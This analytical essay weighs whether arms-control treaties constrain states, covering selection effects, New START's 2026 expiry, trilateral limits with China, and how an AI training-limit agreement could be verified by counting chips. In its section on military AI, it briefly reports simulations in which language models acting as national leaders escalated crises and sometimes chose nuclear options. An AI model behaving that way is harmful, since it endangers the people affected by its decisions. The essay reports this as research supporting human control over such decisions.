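Researchers have tried to correct for the selection problem with statistics. The simplest approach, comparing states that joined a treaty with states that did not, can be very misleading. Suppose 80 of 100 states have little interest in nuclear weapons and a 1 per cent chance of seeking them in any year, while the other 20 are tempted and have a 20 per cent chance. If 76 of the uninterested states and four of the tempted ones join a treaty that has no effect on any of them, members will still have an average chance of about 2 per cent, and non-members about 16 per cent.

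Researchers have tried to correct for this in a well-known dispute over the rules of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Members can accept Article VIII of the IMF's charter, which forbids them to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions without the fund's approval. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that governments that had accepted the article were less likely to impose restrictions, even after allowing for economic conditions and other influences, and concluded that the legal commitment had changed their behaviour.

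Jana von Stein re-examined the same commitment in 2005. The IMF encouraged governments to accept Article VIII only when they were ready to keep it, so those that accepted might have complied anyway, for reasons missing from the data. Von Stein estimated the decision to join and the later behaviour together and found that the unexplained parts of the two were related, which suggested that hidden differences between governments affected both. Once the model allowed for this, the commitment seemed to have little effect of its own. In von Stein's terms, the treaty mostly *screened* states and did little to *constrain* them.

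Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that this method relied on strong assumptions about factors nobody could observe. They instead used *matching*, which pairs each government that had accepted the duty with a similar one that had not, and still found a substantial effect. They also pointed out that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. But researchers can match governments only on things they can measure. The two sides used much the same information and reached different answers largely because they made different assumptions about what was missing from it.

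### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The best-known statistical study of an arms-control treaty, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu in 2016, used matching to test whether the NPT has limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Six of 13 earlier studies linked the treaty with less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*.

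Fuhrmann and Lupu treated each country in each year as one observation. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, then compared members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. Non-members had an estimated 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, nearly six times the 1.14 per cent chance for members.

CSIS explains why even this result is uncertain. Some countries joined the NPT because they did not want nuclear weapons. Others wanted them but joined under pressure from allies or to get help with nuclear energy, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then hindered them. In a third group, one government joined and a later one regretted it but could not leave without revealing its plans. The treaty constrains only the last two groups, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to pretend it belongs to the first.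 Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding, so the NPT probably had some effect.

The finding applies poorly to the great powers, because the NPT allows the United States, Russia and China to keep their weapons. The study measures whether a treaty stops other countries from getting a first bomb, not whether it can stop a nuclear power from building more. A small country that leaves the NPT may also face sanctions or even an attack, often led by these same three powers, but no one can threaten them in the same way.

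### Do treaties work in general?

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published a much broader study. They collected 224 statistical evaluations of treaties, on subjects from human rights to shipping, and combined the results in a *meta-analysis*. Only treaties on trade and finance measurably achieved their aims, and security treaties had no measurable effect.

That answer goes further than the evidence on security treaties. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman say that many treaties outside trade and finance have either failed or not been studied rigorously enough to show a benefit, which are very different possibilities. To compare such varied outcomes, the researchers converted each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A large effect in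 a small, noisy dataset can therefore score lower than a trivial effect in a large one. For example, an estimate of 10 with a standard error of 8 scores 1.25, while an estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1 scores 5.

The study also left out every treaty with only two parties, including SALT, the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty, START I and New START. These would be hard to include even in principle, because the world's two largest nuclear powers joined each one and researchers have no similar country outside the treaty to compare them with.

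Outside trade and finance, the only design feature linked to better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Rules on transparency and oversight made no measurable difference. This supports Downs and colleagues against the managerial school, with two reservations. First, states may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, so the link with enforcement could be a selection effect. Second, transparency in a human-rights treaty often means that a government reports on itself, while in a treaty between two nuclear powers it can mean letting a rival count the warheads on a missile. That information also makes enforcement possible, because either side can respond to a violation by building more weapons.

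Poirier and Hoffman also report that treaties negotiated among fewer countries tended to do better, perhaps because large groups weaken the terms to get everyone to agree. That is mildly encouraging for agreements among two or three great powers, although the study did not test any two-country treaties.

### What happened when New START ended

Statistics are of little use for judging treaties between two nuclear powers, so the next best evidence is what those powers do when a limit disappears. Russia suspended New START in 2023 but promised to respect its limits of 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. On 22 September 2025, President Putin offered to keep to these limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same.

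President Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me". But according to the Russian foreign ministry, Washington had still not formally replied on 4 February 2026 (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). New START expired the next day, and Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" in its place.

On the same day, Axios reported that American and Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed informally keeping to the limits for six months while new talks began. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. The Federation of American Scientists noted that neither president had approved such a deal. Jeffrey Lewis said in a podcast recorded that week, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), that a handshake deal with no verification or agreed definitions would let Russia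 do "basically" whatever it wanted, and probably the United States too.

Both governments then left themselves free to exceed the limits. On 6 February Thomas DiNanno of the State Department said that the United States had stored weapons it could use if the president ordered it. Five days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the limits "only as long as" the United States did. Lavrov's condition resembles the strategy that supports cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but Russia now has no inspectors or data exchanges to check whether the United States is still observing the limits.

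Six months later there were still no negotiations. The Russian newspaper Kommersant cited a source who said that the two countries had no dialogue on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September Peskov said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 11 November Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a group of former Soviet states, regretted that nobody had taken up the Russian offer (Sputnik, *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START*, 2026). The declaration the three presidents issued in Shenzhen eight days later set no limits.

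### How fast could each side upload?

The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many weapons each side could add and how quickly.

| Force | Possible addition | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| US bombers | Up to 800 weapons available | Days or weeks for the hundreds stored at bomber bases |
| US submarines | 400 to 500 warheads, or 800 to 900 in theory | Many months |
| US land-based missiles | Up to 400 warheads | Slow, and several years to refill 50 empty silos |
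| Russian bombers | Hundreds of weapons | Relatively quick |
| Russian submarines | 200 to 300 warheads | Limits similar to the American ones |
| Russian land-based missiles | About 400 warheads | Limits similar to the American ones |

Both sides could nearly double their deployed arsenals by loading as many weapons as they can, but they have practical reasons not to. A submarine whose missiles all carry eight warheads gives planners fewer options for a small strike. Each submarine also has to return to port for loading. About half of the 400 American land-based missiles could carry three warheads instead of one, but the crews and money needed to convert them are already committed to a delayed modernisation programme. Nuclear weapons on bombers are more exposed to accidents and terrorist attacks than weapons in storage.

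Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START, warned senators in February that Russia could pull ahead if the United States ignored Putin's offer and started an arms race. The United States might therefore have good reasons to hold back even without a treaty.

### Have they stayed within the limits?

Public evidence up to early December 2026 does not establish whether the United States or Russia has exceeded the New START limits. It does suggest that the United States had not reopened the submarine tubes it disabled under the treaty. In the October article *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*, Howard (2026), an American naval officer, still counts 20 working tubes on each submarine out of an original 24.

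This does not rule out an upload, because missiles in the working tubes can carry more warheads than they usually do. Lewis expected that American submarines might leave port with heavier loads and that the Russians would not know. Moscow has been suspicious. In July its envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed the end of the limits on Washington's readiness to use its reserve capacity, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026). As reported, he was complaining about what the United States might do, which is weaker than charging that it had already exceeded the limits.

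### What restraint or a build-up would prove

A treaty can go on affecting behaviour after it ends, so if the United States and Russia turn out to have stayed below 1,550 warheads since New START expired, that would not show that the treaty never held them back. Both countries planned their new missiles, submarines and bombers on the assumption that the limits would last, and changing those plans will take years. Each may also be holding back because it expects the other to do so, an expectation that the treaty helped to create. The first year after expiry is an especially poor test, since most ways of loading more warheads onto existing missiles and bombers take many months and are hard to see from outside.

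A build-up would be stronger evidence that New START had mattered, but it could have other causes. American officials were already considering one while the treaty was in force. In June 2024 Pranay Vaddi, an adviser to President Biden, said the United States might need to deploy more weapons in the coming years if its adversaries' arsenals kept growing. China's build-up might have led the United States to leave the treaty even if it had had another decade to run.

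A rough calculation shows how much these doubts matter. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that New START did or did not hold down deployed warheads. The chance of a visible build-up in the first year might be 20 per cent if it did and 5 per cent if it did not. Seeing no build-up should then lower their belief that it did only from 50 to about 46 per cent, while seeing one should raise it to 80 per cent. But if China's growth raises the chance of a build-up with no treaty effect from 5 to 15 per cent, seeing one should raise that belief to only about 57 per cent.

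The expiry of New START in 2026 has one advantage over a withdrawal as a test of whether treaty limits change what states do. A state that withdraws usually already wants to do something the treaty forbids, so a later build-up does not show that leaving caused it. New START's expiry date was set in 2021, when both sides used the only extension the treaty allowed, so neither chose it in response to events in 2026. But both had five years to prepare, and verification had already collapsed, so the expiry tests only the effect of the limits without inspections or data exchanges.

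Two pieces of evidence from before the expiry suggest that the limits had some effect. In its last declaration, Russia was one deployed warhead below the cap. That could happen by chance, but it is more likely if a government is managing its forces to comply. Congress also funded the reopening of the American submarine tubes but delayed the work until the limits had lapsed. Neither example shows a large effect, because the Russian figure is a single count of a number that changes all the time, and the submarine project is modest and may face opposition inside the government.

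The best evidence in the next few years would come from comparing weapons that New START limited with those it did not. Its counting rule for bombers let each side load more nuclear weapons onto them without exceeding the warhead limit, and it did not limit short-range nuclear weapons. If bomber and short-range weapons keep growing at their old pace while the number of warheads on long-range missiles jumps, New START was probably holding that number down. If all three jump together, a worsening rivalry is the more likely cause.

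## Can three rivals agree on limits?

New START limited only the United States and Russia. That made sense in 2010, when each had far more nuclear weapons than anyone else, but China's arsenal has since grown so much that the Trump administration wants China in any new deal. A third party makes limits harder to agree on and keep, even if all three countries would prefer a deal to an arms race.

### Three unequal arsenals

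The American stockpile held 3,748 warheads in September 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). That was 88 per cent below its 1967 peak. In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that Russia has about 4,600 warheads and China more than 600.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) notes that Washington had not disclosed its estimate of the Russian total for more than three decades. The figure includes up to 2,000 warheads for shorter-range weapons, and the Bulletin estimates that the true total is somewhat lower. These numbers exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, which is why press reports often give totals above 5,000 for both the United States and Russia.

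China is adding about 100 warheads a year, according to Pentagon figures in Roll Call (2026). Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, cite a projection that China will have 1,500 warheads by 2035. At 100 a year, China would need more than 30 years to reach the 2023 American total.

### The arithmetic of three

Let a, b and c be the sizes of the three arsenals, and suppose each country insists on having at least as many weapons as the other two combined:

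a ≥ b + c

b ≥ a + c

c ≥ a + b

Adding the three inequalities gives a + b + c ≥ 2(a + b + c). Because the total can't be negative, this is true only if it is zero, so all three demands can be met only if no country has any weapons.

Two such demands are enough to rule out a deal. If the United States and Russia insist on matching both rivals combined and China does not, the first two lines together still require c to be zero. Suppose China stays at 600 warheads and Russia starts at 4,600. The United States builds up to 5,200, Russia responds by going to 5,800, and the United States then needs 6,400, even though China has added no warheads.

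If each country requires an arsenal at least a fraction k the size of its rivals' combined total, adding the three requirements together shows that k can be at most one half. At exactly one half, all three arsenals must be equal. Under equal caps of 1,000 warheads, each country would face 2,000 if the other two sided against it.

No government states its demands this bluntly. American officials talk about deterring two rivals, which does not require matching them. Robert Kadlec, an assistant secretary of war, told a House subcommittee in March that the challenge was "deterring two nuclear peers, China and Russia, simultaneously", in testimony reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026). If a country needs 300 warheads left after an attack, and 60 per cent of its force would survive, it needs 500 to begin with, whether its rivals have 1,000 or 2,000 between them.

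But the share of a country's weapons that survives an attack may fall as the attackers add weapons. The United States also aims some of its weapons at its rivals' nuclear forces, so each new Chinese silo gives American planners another target. The arithmetic therefore describes an extreme case, but the pressure to build more weapons is real.

### One violation, two broken promises

A third party also makes retaliation less precise. Under a two-party treaty, a state that builds up in response to cheating threatens only the cheater. With three parties, it also threatens a country that may have done nothing wrong. If the United States put extra warheads on its submarines in response to a Chinese violation, it could also use them against Russia. Moscow would then have to decide whether the American build-up was a fair response to China or an excuse. If Russia built up too, a Chinese violation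 would have ended restraint between two countries that had both complied.

Suppose each party to a treaty has a 5 per cent chance each year of breaking or leaving it, and either act ends the treaty for everyone. A two-party treaty then has about a 36 per cent chance of lasting ten years, and a three-party treaty about 21 per cent.

The naval treaties between the world wars show that several powers can agree on limits, even unequal ones. The Washington treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, or 30 per cent of the other two combined. Japan accepted this partly because the treaty also barred the Americans and the British from building new fortifications across much of the western Pacific, which made their larger fleets less dangerous to Japan. Distance protects a country much less against missiles that can cross the Pacific in about half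 an hour.

Under the London treaty of 1930, if a country not bound by its limits on smaller warships built enough to threaten one of the three parties that were, that party could announce an increase, and the other two could then add ships in proportion. A modern treaty could let the United States and Russia raise their caps by a fixed amount if China passed a certain number. This would keep a Chinese build-up from destroying the agreement, but the caps would still rise.

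### What each government wants

The United States wants China included. *Trilateral Arms Control?* (Santoro, Arbatov and Zhao, 2020) recounts that President Trump called for a pact with both Russia and China soon after the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019. In 2020 he tried and failed to start three-way talks, then refused a simple extension of New START. The Arms Control Association notes that the extension was left to President Biden. The United States argues that a treaty with Russia alone would constrain it while China kept building. But insisting on all three can prevent an agreement between the two countries that already have most of the weapons.

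Trump raised a three-way cap on warheads with President Xi in Beijing in May 2026 and said he got "a very positive response", according to the Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting emphasised a broader strategic understanding, while the White House's emphasised trade.

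China says the two countries with by far the largest arsenals must cut them first. When Trump spoke of three-way reductions in August 2025, the Chinese foreign ministry rejected the goal within days, according to an opinion piece in The Hill. China also says its promise never to use nuclear weapons first makes its smaller force purely defensive.

The disparity is real. To come down to 600 warheads, the United States would have to cut its stockpile by 84 per cent and Russia by 87 per cent. But Beijing does not seem to have set a figure at which it would join, so Washington and Moscow cannot know whether a given cut would bring China in. China's argument also gets a little weaker every year as its own arsenal grows.

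A small arsenal gives China two further reasons for caution. Inspectors who learned where its weapons were would expose a larger share of its force than of Russia's. Missile defences would also matter more. If American interceptors could stop 100 warheads, a country with 1,000 left after a first strike would lose a tenth of its retaliation, while one with 150 left would lose two-thirds.

China has also made talks depend on other disputes. In November 2023 it held its first arms-control consultations with the United States in almost five years, but it suspended them in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. The size of the two countries' arsenals had little to do with that decision, so an American offer of deeper cuts might not have prevented it.

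Russia says nuclear arms cannot be separated from the rest of its relationship with the West. When it suspended New START in 2023, it tied its return to an end to American support for Ukraine and to talks that included Britain and France. But Kimball notes in *The Deal That Trump Can Secure With Russia* that Putin later expressed interest in nuclear talks without insisting on a condition he had set in 2023.

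Britain and France have about 500 warheads between them, not far short of China's total. For Moscow, an equal cap with the United States leaves two of America's nuclear-armed allies uncounted. Britain and France reply that their forces are far too small to include, and China makes much the same argument about its own. Washington therefore has trouble rejecting the argument from Beijing while accepting it from London and Paris. Including both allies would also worsen the numerical imbalance, since under five equal caps each country would face four times its own number of warheads.

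In May 2026, days after Trump visited Beijing, Putin and Xi issued a joint statement that called the planned US missile shield, Golden Dome, a threat to strategic stability and criticised Washington for letting New START expire, according to Gulf Today (2026). The South China Morning Post reports that they also agreed to stay in touch on nuclear arms control. This makes the American fear of facing both at once more reasonable, although Russia and China could still fall out.

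Each of the three governments is waiting for someone else to act. The United States wants China to join, China wants the United States and Russia to cut first, and Russia wants Britain and France included. In *Arms Control Is Not Dead Yet* (2025), Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team on New START, proposes that Washington negotiate with Moscow and Beijing in parallel. The two sets of talks could cover different subjects and move at different speeds. But the United States has only one arsenal, so any limit it accepted in one negotiation would affect what it could offer in the other.

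### Two sentences from Shenzhen

Two days before the Shenzhen summit, Höller (2026) reported in *Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi* that the Trump administration had surprised many observers by pushing to discuss nuclear reductions there. In Xinhua's text of the 19 November declaration, nuclear weapons are the last of four numbered points, after United Nations reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts.

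The declaration by Trump, Xi and Putin has two sentences on nuclear weapons. One repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and the other commits the three countries to "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The presidents set no limits, did not promise to negotiate any, and did not mention New START, inspections or missile defence. Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda.

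At a news conference afterwards, Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). No treaty can force a great power to comply either, but an arms treaty sets specific limits that the other parties can check. The Shenzhen declaration contains almost no commitments specific enough to check.

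The three countries had already endorsed the sentence on nuclear war in January 2022, together with Britain and France. Less than two months later, Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting that it might use nuclear weapons. The promise of a dialogue is new, and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three governments would continue to coordinate at working level. The dialogue could matter if officials use it to discuss numbers of weapons, but they may find it easier to talk about proliferation, which mostly concerns other countries' weapons.

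As of early December, no public report gives a date for the talks. Trump and Xi may meet again this month at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

### A pledge to stay below 700

Two days after the summit, Lewis proposed an agenda for the dialogue. Each president would state that his country will keep no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, the same limit as in New START, as long as the other two do the same. Each government would also declare which of its weapons fall under the limit. The three would count one another's missiles and bombers by satellite, without inspections.

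Lewis's estimates are below, with a column added for the room that each country would have under the limit.

| Deployed forces | Land-based missiles | Submarine missiles | Heavy bombers | Total | Room below 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (September 2022) | 396 | 220 | 43 | 659 | 41 |
| Russia (September 2022) | 310 | about 160 | up to 70 | 540 | 160 |
| China (2025) | 400 | up to 72 | about 20 | about 492 | about 208 |
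| China, if every launcher is loaded | 550 | up to 72 | about 20 | about 642 | about 58 |

Limiting delivery vehicles would partly answer China's complaint about unequal arsenals. China has about 13 per cent as many warheads as Russia, but about 91 per cent as many deployed missiles and bombers. No country would have to dismantle anything, and China would not have to accept a lower limit than the others. The limit would also address Lewis's main worry, that China's open-ended growth will push first the United States and then Russia to expand, and that such plans are hard to stop once governments have paid for them.

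The pledge's most obvious weakness, as Lewis acknowledges, is that it would not limit warheads. Russia can put several warheads on each of its submarine-launched missiles and on most of its land-based ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. China could deploy 2,100 warheads, more than three times its present stockpile, by putting three on each of 700 missiles. The pledge would also leave out Russia's shorter-range weapons.

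The counting rules would be awkward too. China's H-6N bomber does not fit neatly into definitions that negotiators wrote for American and Russian aircraft. China's empty silos are a bigger problem, because China could fill them quickly and outsiders might not know how many were full. Counting every silo as loaded would remove that doubt and still leave China under the limit, at about 642. But it would put the United States, which keeps 50 empty silos of its own, over the limit at about 709.

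The pledge might therefore constrain American plans sooner than Chinese ones. If the United States reopened the 56 submarine tubes it disabled under New START and put a missile in each, it could reach about 715 without changing its silos. A government that wanted to keep those options would have reason to refuse the pledge, even though it is under the limit today. The last official American and Russian counts are both four years old.

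Like any three-way deal, the pledge could collapse if one country left, and it would be easy to drop because it is only a political commitment. Still, it could start at once. Lewis presents it as a way to buy time for talks, and it is better suited to that than to replacing a treaty.

### Do the three want compatible things?

A limit can last only if all three governments prefer it to an arms race. David Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that they do not. He describes the United States as a status quo power that wants stability to preserve the existing international order, and Russia and China as arming to replace that order. A limit that helped the United States preserve it would therefore defeat Russia and China's purpose in arming.

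Trachtenberg recommends keeping lines of communication open but warns against turning discussion into negotiation, because he expects talks to reveal how far apart the three countries are. By that standard, the vague Shenzhen dialogue is about as much as Washington should want, and Lewis's pledge would go too far.

His argument is strongest on China, which has rejected three-way talks for years while its arsenal has grown quickly. But the Soviet Union also wanted to change the international order, and it still carried out the INF Treaty's cuts. Three months after Trachtenberg's paper appeared, Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year. Russia had little to give up and would have admitted no inspectors, but the offer still counts against the claim that Moscow has no interest in mutual restraint.

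Whether China would accept limits depends largely on why it is expanding its nuclear arsenal. If it wants enough weapons to be sure of retaliating after an American attack, it may accept a cap once it has them, provided that American missile defences do not keep raising the number it needs. If it wants to match or overtake the United States, it will probably refuse any cap that would prevent that. So far, its new missile silos are consistent with either aim.

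Lewis's proposal could help distinguish between these views. China can reasonably refuse a treaty that would freeze it at a sixth of the American stockpile, so that refusal is weak evidence of its aims. It would find it harder to justify refusing to promise to stay under a limit on missiles and bombers that is the same for all three countries and about 200 above its present force. Such a refusal would be some evidence for Trachtenberg's view, though Beijing might also refuse because it objects to declaring its forces. Acceptance would prove less, because China could sign and still add warheads for years before the limit constrained it.

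## Would the three powers keep an agreement on artificial intelligence?

Xinhua's published text of the Shenzhen declaration does not mention artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China have begun to discuss AI but have set no limits, and Russia is not part of their talks. The three powers therefore have no record of keeping or breaking AI agreements. The best guide to whether they would keep a promise is whether they could check each other's compliance and how much a government would gain by breaking it.

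### From Lima to Shenzhen

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. It was a political commitment, and neither side offered the other a way to check it.

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They had already held a first round of dialogue within their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

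The two official texts, reprinted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely except in their term for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese text uses "AI". The name matters little, but one side's report of a conversation can evidently differ from what the other side will put in writing.

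In late September the incident channel was still only a concept, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. The two sides had not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, or whether either side can set the reporting threshold alone. They need some threshold, since Stanford University's AI Index counted 362 AI safety incidents in 2025.

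Huxiu also recounts a CNN story about the kind of accident such a channel might keep from escalating. In the spring, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and it wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. Aircraft had already taken off when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the planned boarding. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has linked the episode to the channel.

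On 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen summit, President Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, Reuters reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in a television interview the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he described the agreement as covering only "major military actions", and then as a rule about launching major operations. A general who ordered an offensive and then let drones choose their own targets would comply with the last version but violate the first.

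*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Bessent gave this account in an interview, not in a signed text, and that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Until they do, nobody can say what would violate it.

Russia has promised even less. In December 2024 it was one of three countries to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. It signed the Shenzhen declaration, but the declaration does not commit it to anything on AI.

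### What could an agreement limit?

An AI agreement could cover how armed forces use the technology, which weapons they build with it, or how powerful a model anyone may create.

| Object of the agreement | What others could count | What a cheater would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Military use, such as a human decision before any nuclear launch | Almost nothing in peacetime | Little for nuclear launches; speed in a conventional war |
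| Particular weapons, such as drones that choose their own targets | The drones, but not the software that controls them | An edge in battle that grows with the number of weapons |
| Training of the most capable models | Chips, data centres and electricity | Possibly a decisive lead |

A rule that humans must control nuclear launches is the hardest of these to check and probably the easiest to keep. It is hard to check because, like China's no-first-use pledge, it concerns a decision that leaders would make in a war. But few leaders would want a machine that could start a nuclear war without them, except perhaps in a government that expects a first strike to kill its leaders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes experiments that give governments another reason for caution. Researchers had five language models play national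 leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A later study of 12 models found similar problems. Those models are now old, and simulated crises differ from real ones, but the results suggest that keeping humans in charge serves each country's own interest, so a promise to do it may not change much.

The temptation to skip human approval is stronger in conventional war, because a side that waits for it may lose to one that does not. A human who spends two seconds approving each target is still "involved", so even an inspector inside the command post might struggle to tell whether an army was complying.

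Vaynman and Volpe place drones in a "dead zone" where inspections are both necessary and dangerous, and limits on particular weapons face the same problem. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical, and new software could turn one into the other. The change would resemble loading stored warheads onto missiles, but could be much faster. Negotiators could respond as they did in START I, by assuming the worst about every weapon of a given type and limiting the total. Armed forces would then have to accept a cap on drones they now use legally and in large numbers.

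A limit on AI training would involve large, expensive equipment that other countries can count, but a successful cheater might gain more than from any other arms-control violation. Most work on verification has therefore concentrated on training limits.

### Accounting for chips

Developers create a modern AI model by *training* it, which means having thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers, often for months. The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, called FLOP. That number is roughly

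chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds

so a state that knows how many chips its rival has, and what they are doing, can set an upper limit on the models its rival could be training.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must first confirm that a state has described its declared computing accurately and that the resulting models have the properties the rules require. They must then confirm that the state is doing no undeclared computing, either in data centres they know about or in hidden ones.

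In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart recommend finding hidden sites by tracking chips more than by searching for buildings. Few companies can make advanced chips, so monitors can record new chips as they leave the factory. Inspectors would count the chips already in data centres, then use cameras to check that none leave.

At declared sites, the state would keep a register of what its chips do, and inspectors would check it. They might, for example, repeat part of the declared work in a separate data centre that both sides trust and compare the results. If they could confirm enough of the register, too little unverified computing time would remain for a forbidden training run.

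A data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If inspectors can account for 96 per cent of that, the rest comes to about 5 × 10²³, half of a limit set at 10²⁴. After two months, the unexplained computing would be enough for one forbidden run. To rule out such a run over a whole year, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the computing. An error rate of 1 per cent, which would be a small mistake in counting missiles, could hide a serious violation here.

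Staff are another source of evidence, because training a leading model takes many skilled people, any of whom might report a violation or give inconsistent answers in an interview. Intelligence agencies can also look for unusual purchases, construction or electricity use. Baker and colleagues combine these human methods with three technical ones into six "layers" of verification.

| Layer | How it would help | State of readiness |
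|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices approved by both sides compare the traffic between chips with the declared work | Needs development; could fit existing chips |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices test whether the declared work adds up | Needs development; could fit existing chips |
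| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to use; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Simple, with precedents; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Each state gathers its own evidence | Already possible; hard to prove findings to others |

Several layers are useful because one may catch a violation that another misses. If each had a 40 per cent chance of detecting a violation within a year, and the chances were independent, three layers would have a 78 per cent chance of detecting it and six would have a 95 per cent chance. Six layers would just pass the 94 per cent threshold in the earlier example of a decisive gain from cheating. But the three human layers, which governments could use soonest, are not fully independent, because a secret that only a few loyal people know is hard for whistleblowers, interviewers and spies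 alike to discover.

### How much of this would work today?

Both studies find that the most reliable technical methods do not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart write that the vast majority of the approaches they examined need years of research. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until engineers make substantial progress, and they call for pilot programmes and independent teams to attack the designs. They outline a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but many of the devices have not been built or tested.

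The studies differ on how to verify an agreement that comes before the technology is ready. Scher and Thiergart would rely more on inspectors, who could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately. They therefore think verification of many agreements is probably feasible even at short notice, given enough political will. They also see promise in limiting the connections between groups of chips, so that a group could answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. This would need physical access and small changes to existing equipment, but no access to the owner's code. They estimate that a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its work could be ready in under two years.

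Baker and colleagues put more weight on protecting secrets. They want methods that confirm compliance without exposing a company's models, data or code, and they warn that badly designed verification could concentrate information and power. The transparency-security trade-off arises here too, and it is more acute than with missiles because anyone who copies a model has it, while an inspector who learns a missile's location still does not have the missile.

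Relying on access is therefore more realistic technically than politically. Washington already accuses Chinese companies of copying American models, according to Huxiu, and would be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors near those models. Counting chips and monitoring the entrances to the buildings that house them would reveal much less, so inspections could sensibly start there. However, these checks would establish only where the chips are, and inspectors would still need another way to find out what they are being used for.

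### A draft treaty for Washington and Beijing

The most complete design for such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that believes advanced AI could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose to stop anyone from building *superintelligence*, AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, until people know how to build it safely. They expect this could take decades.

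The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. People could go on using existing models. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed above, 16 such chips would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while 10,000 would need a little over two days.

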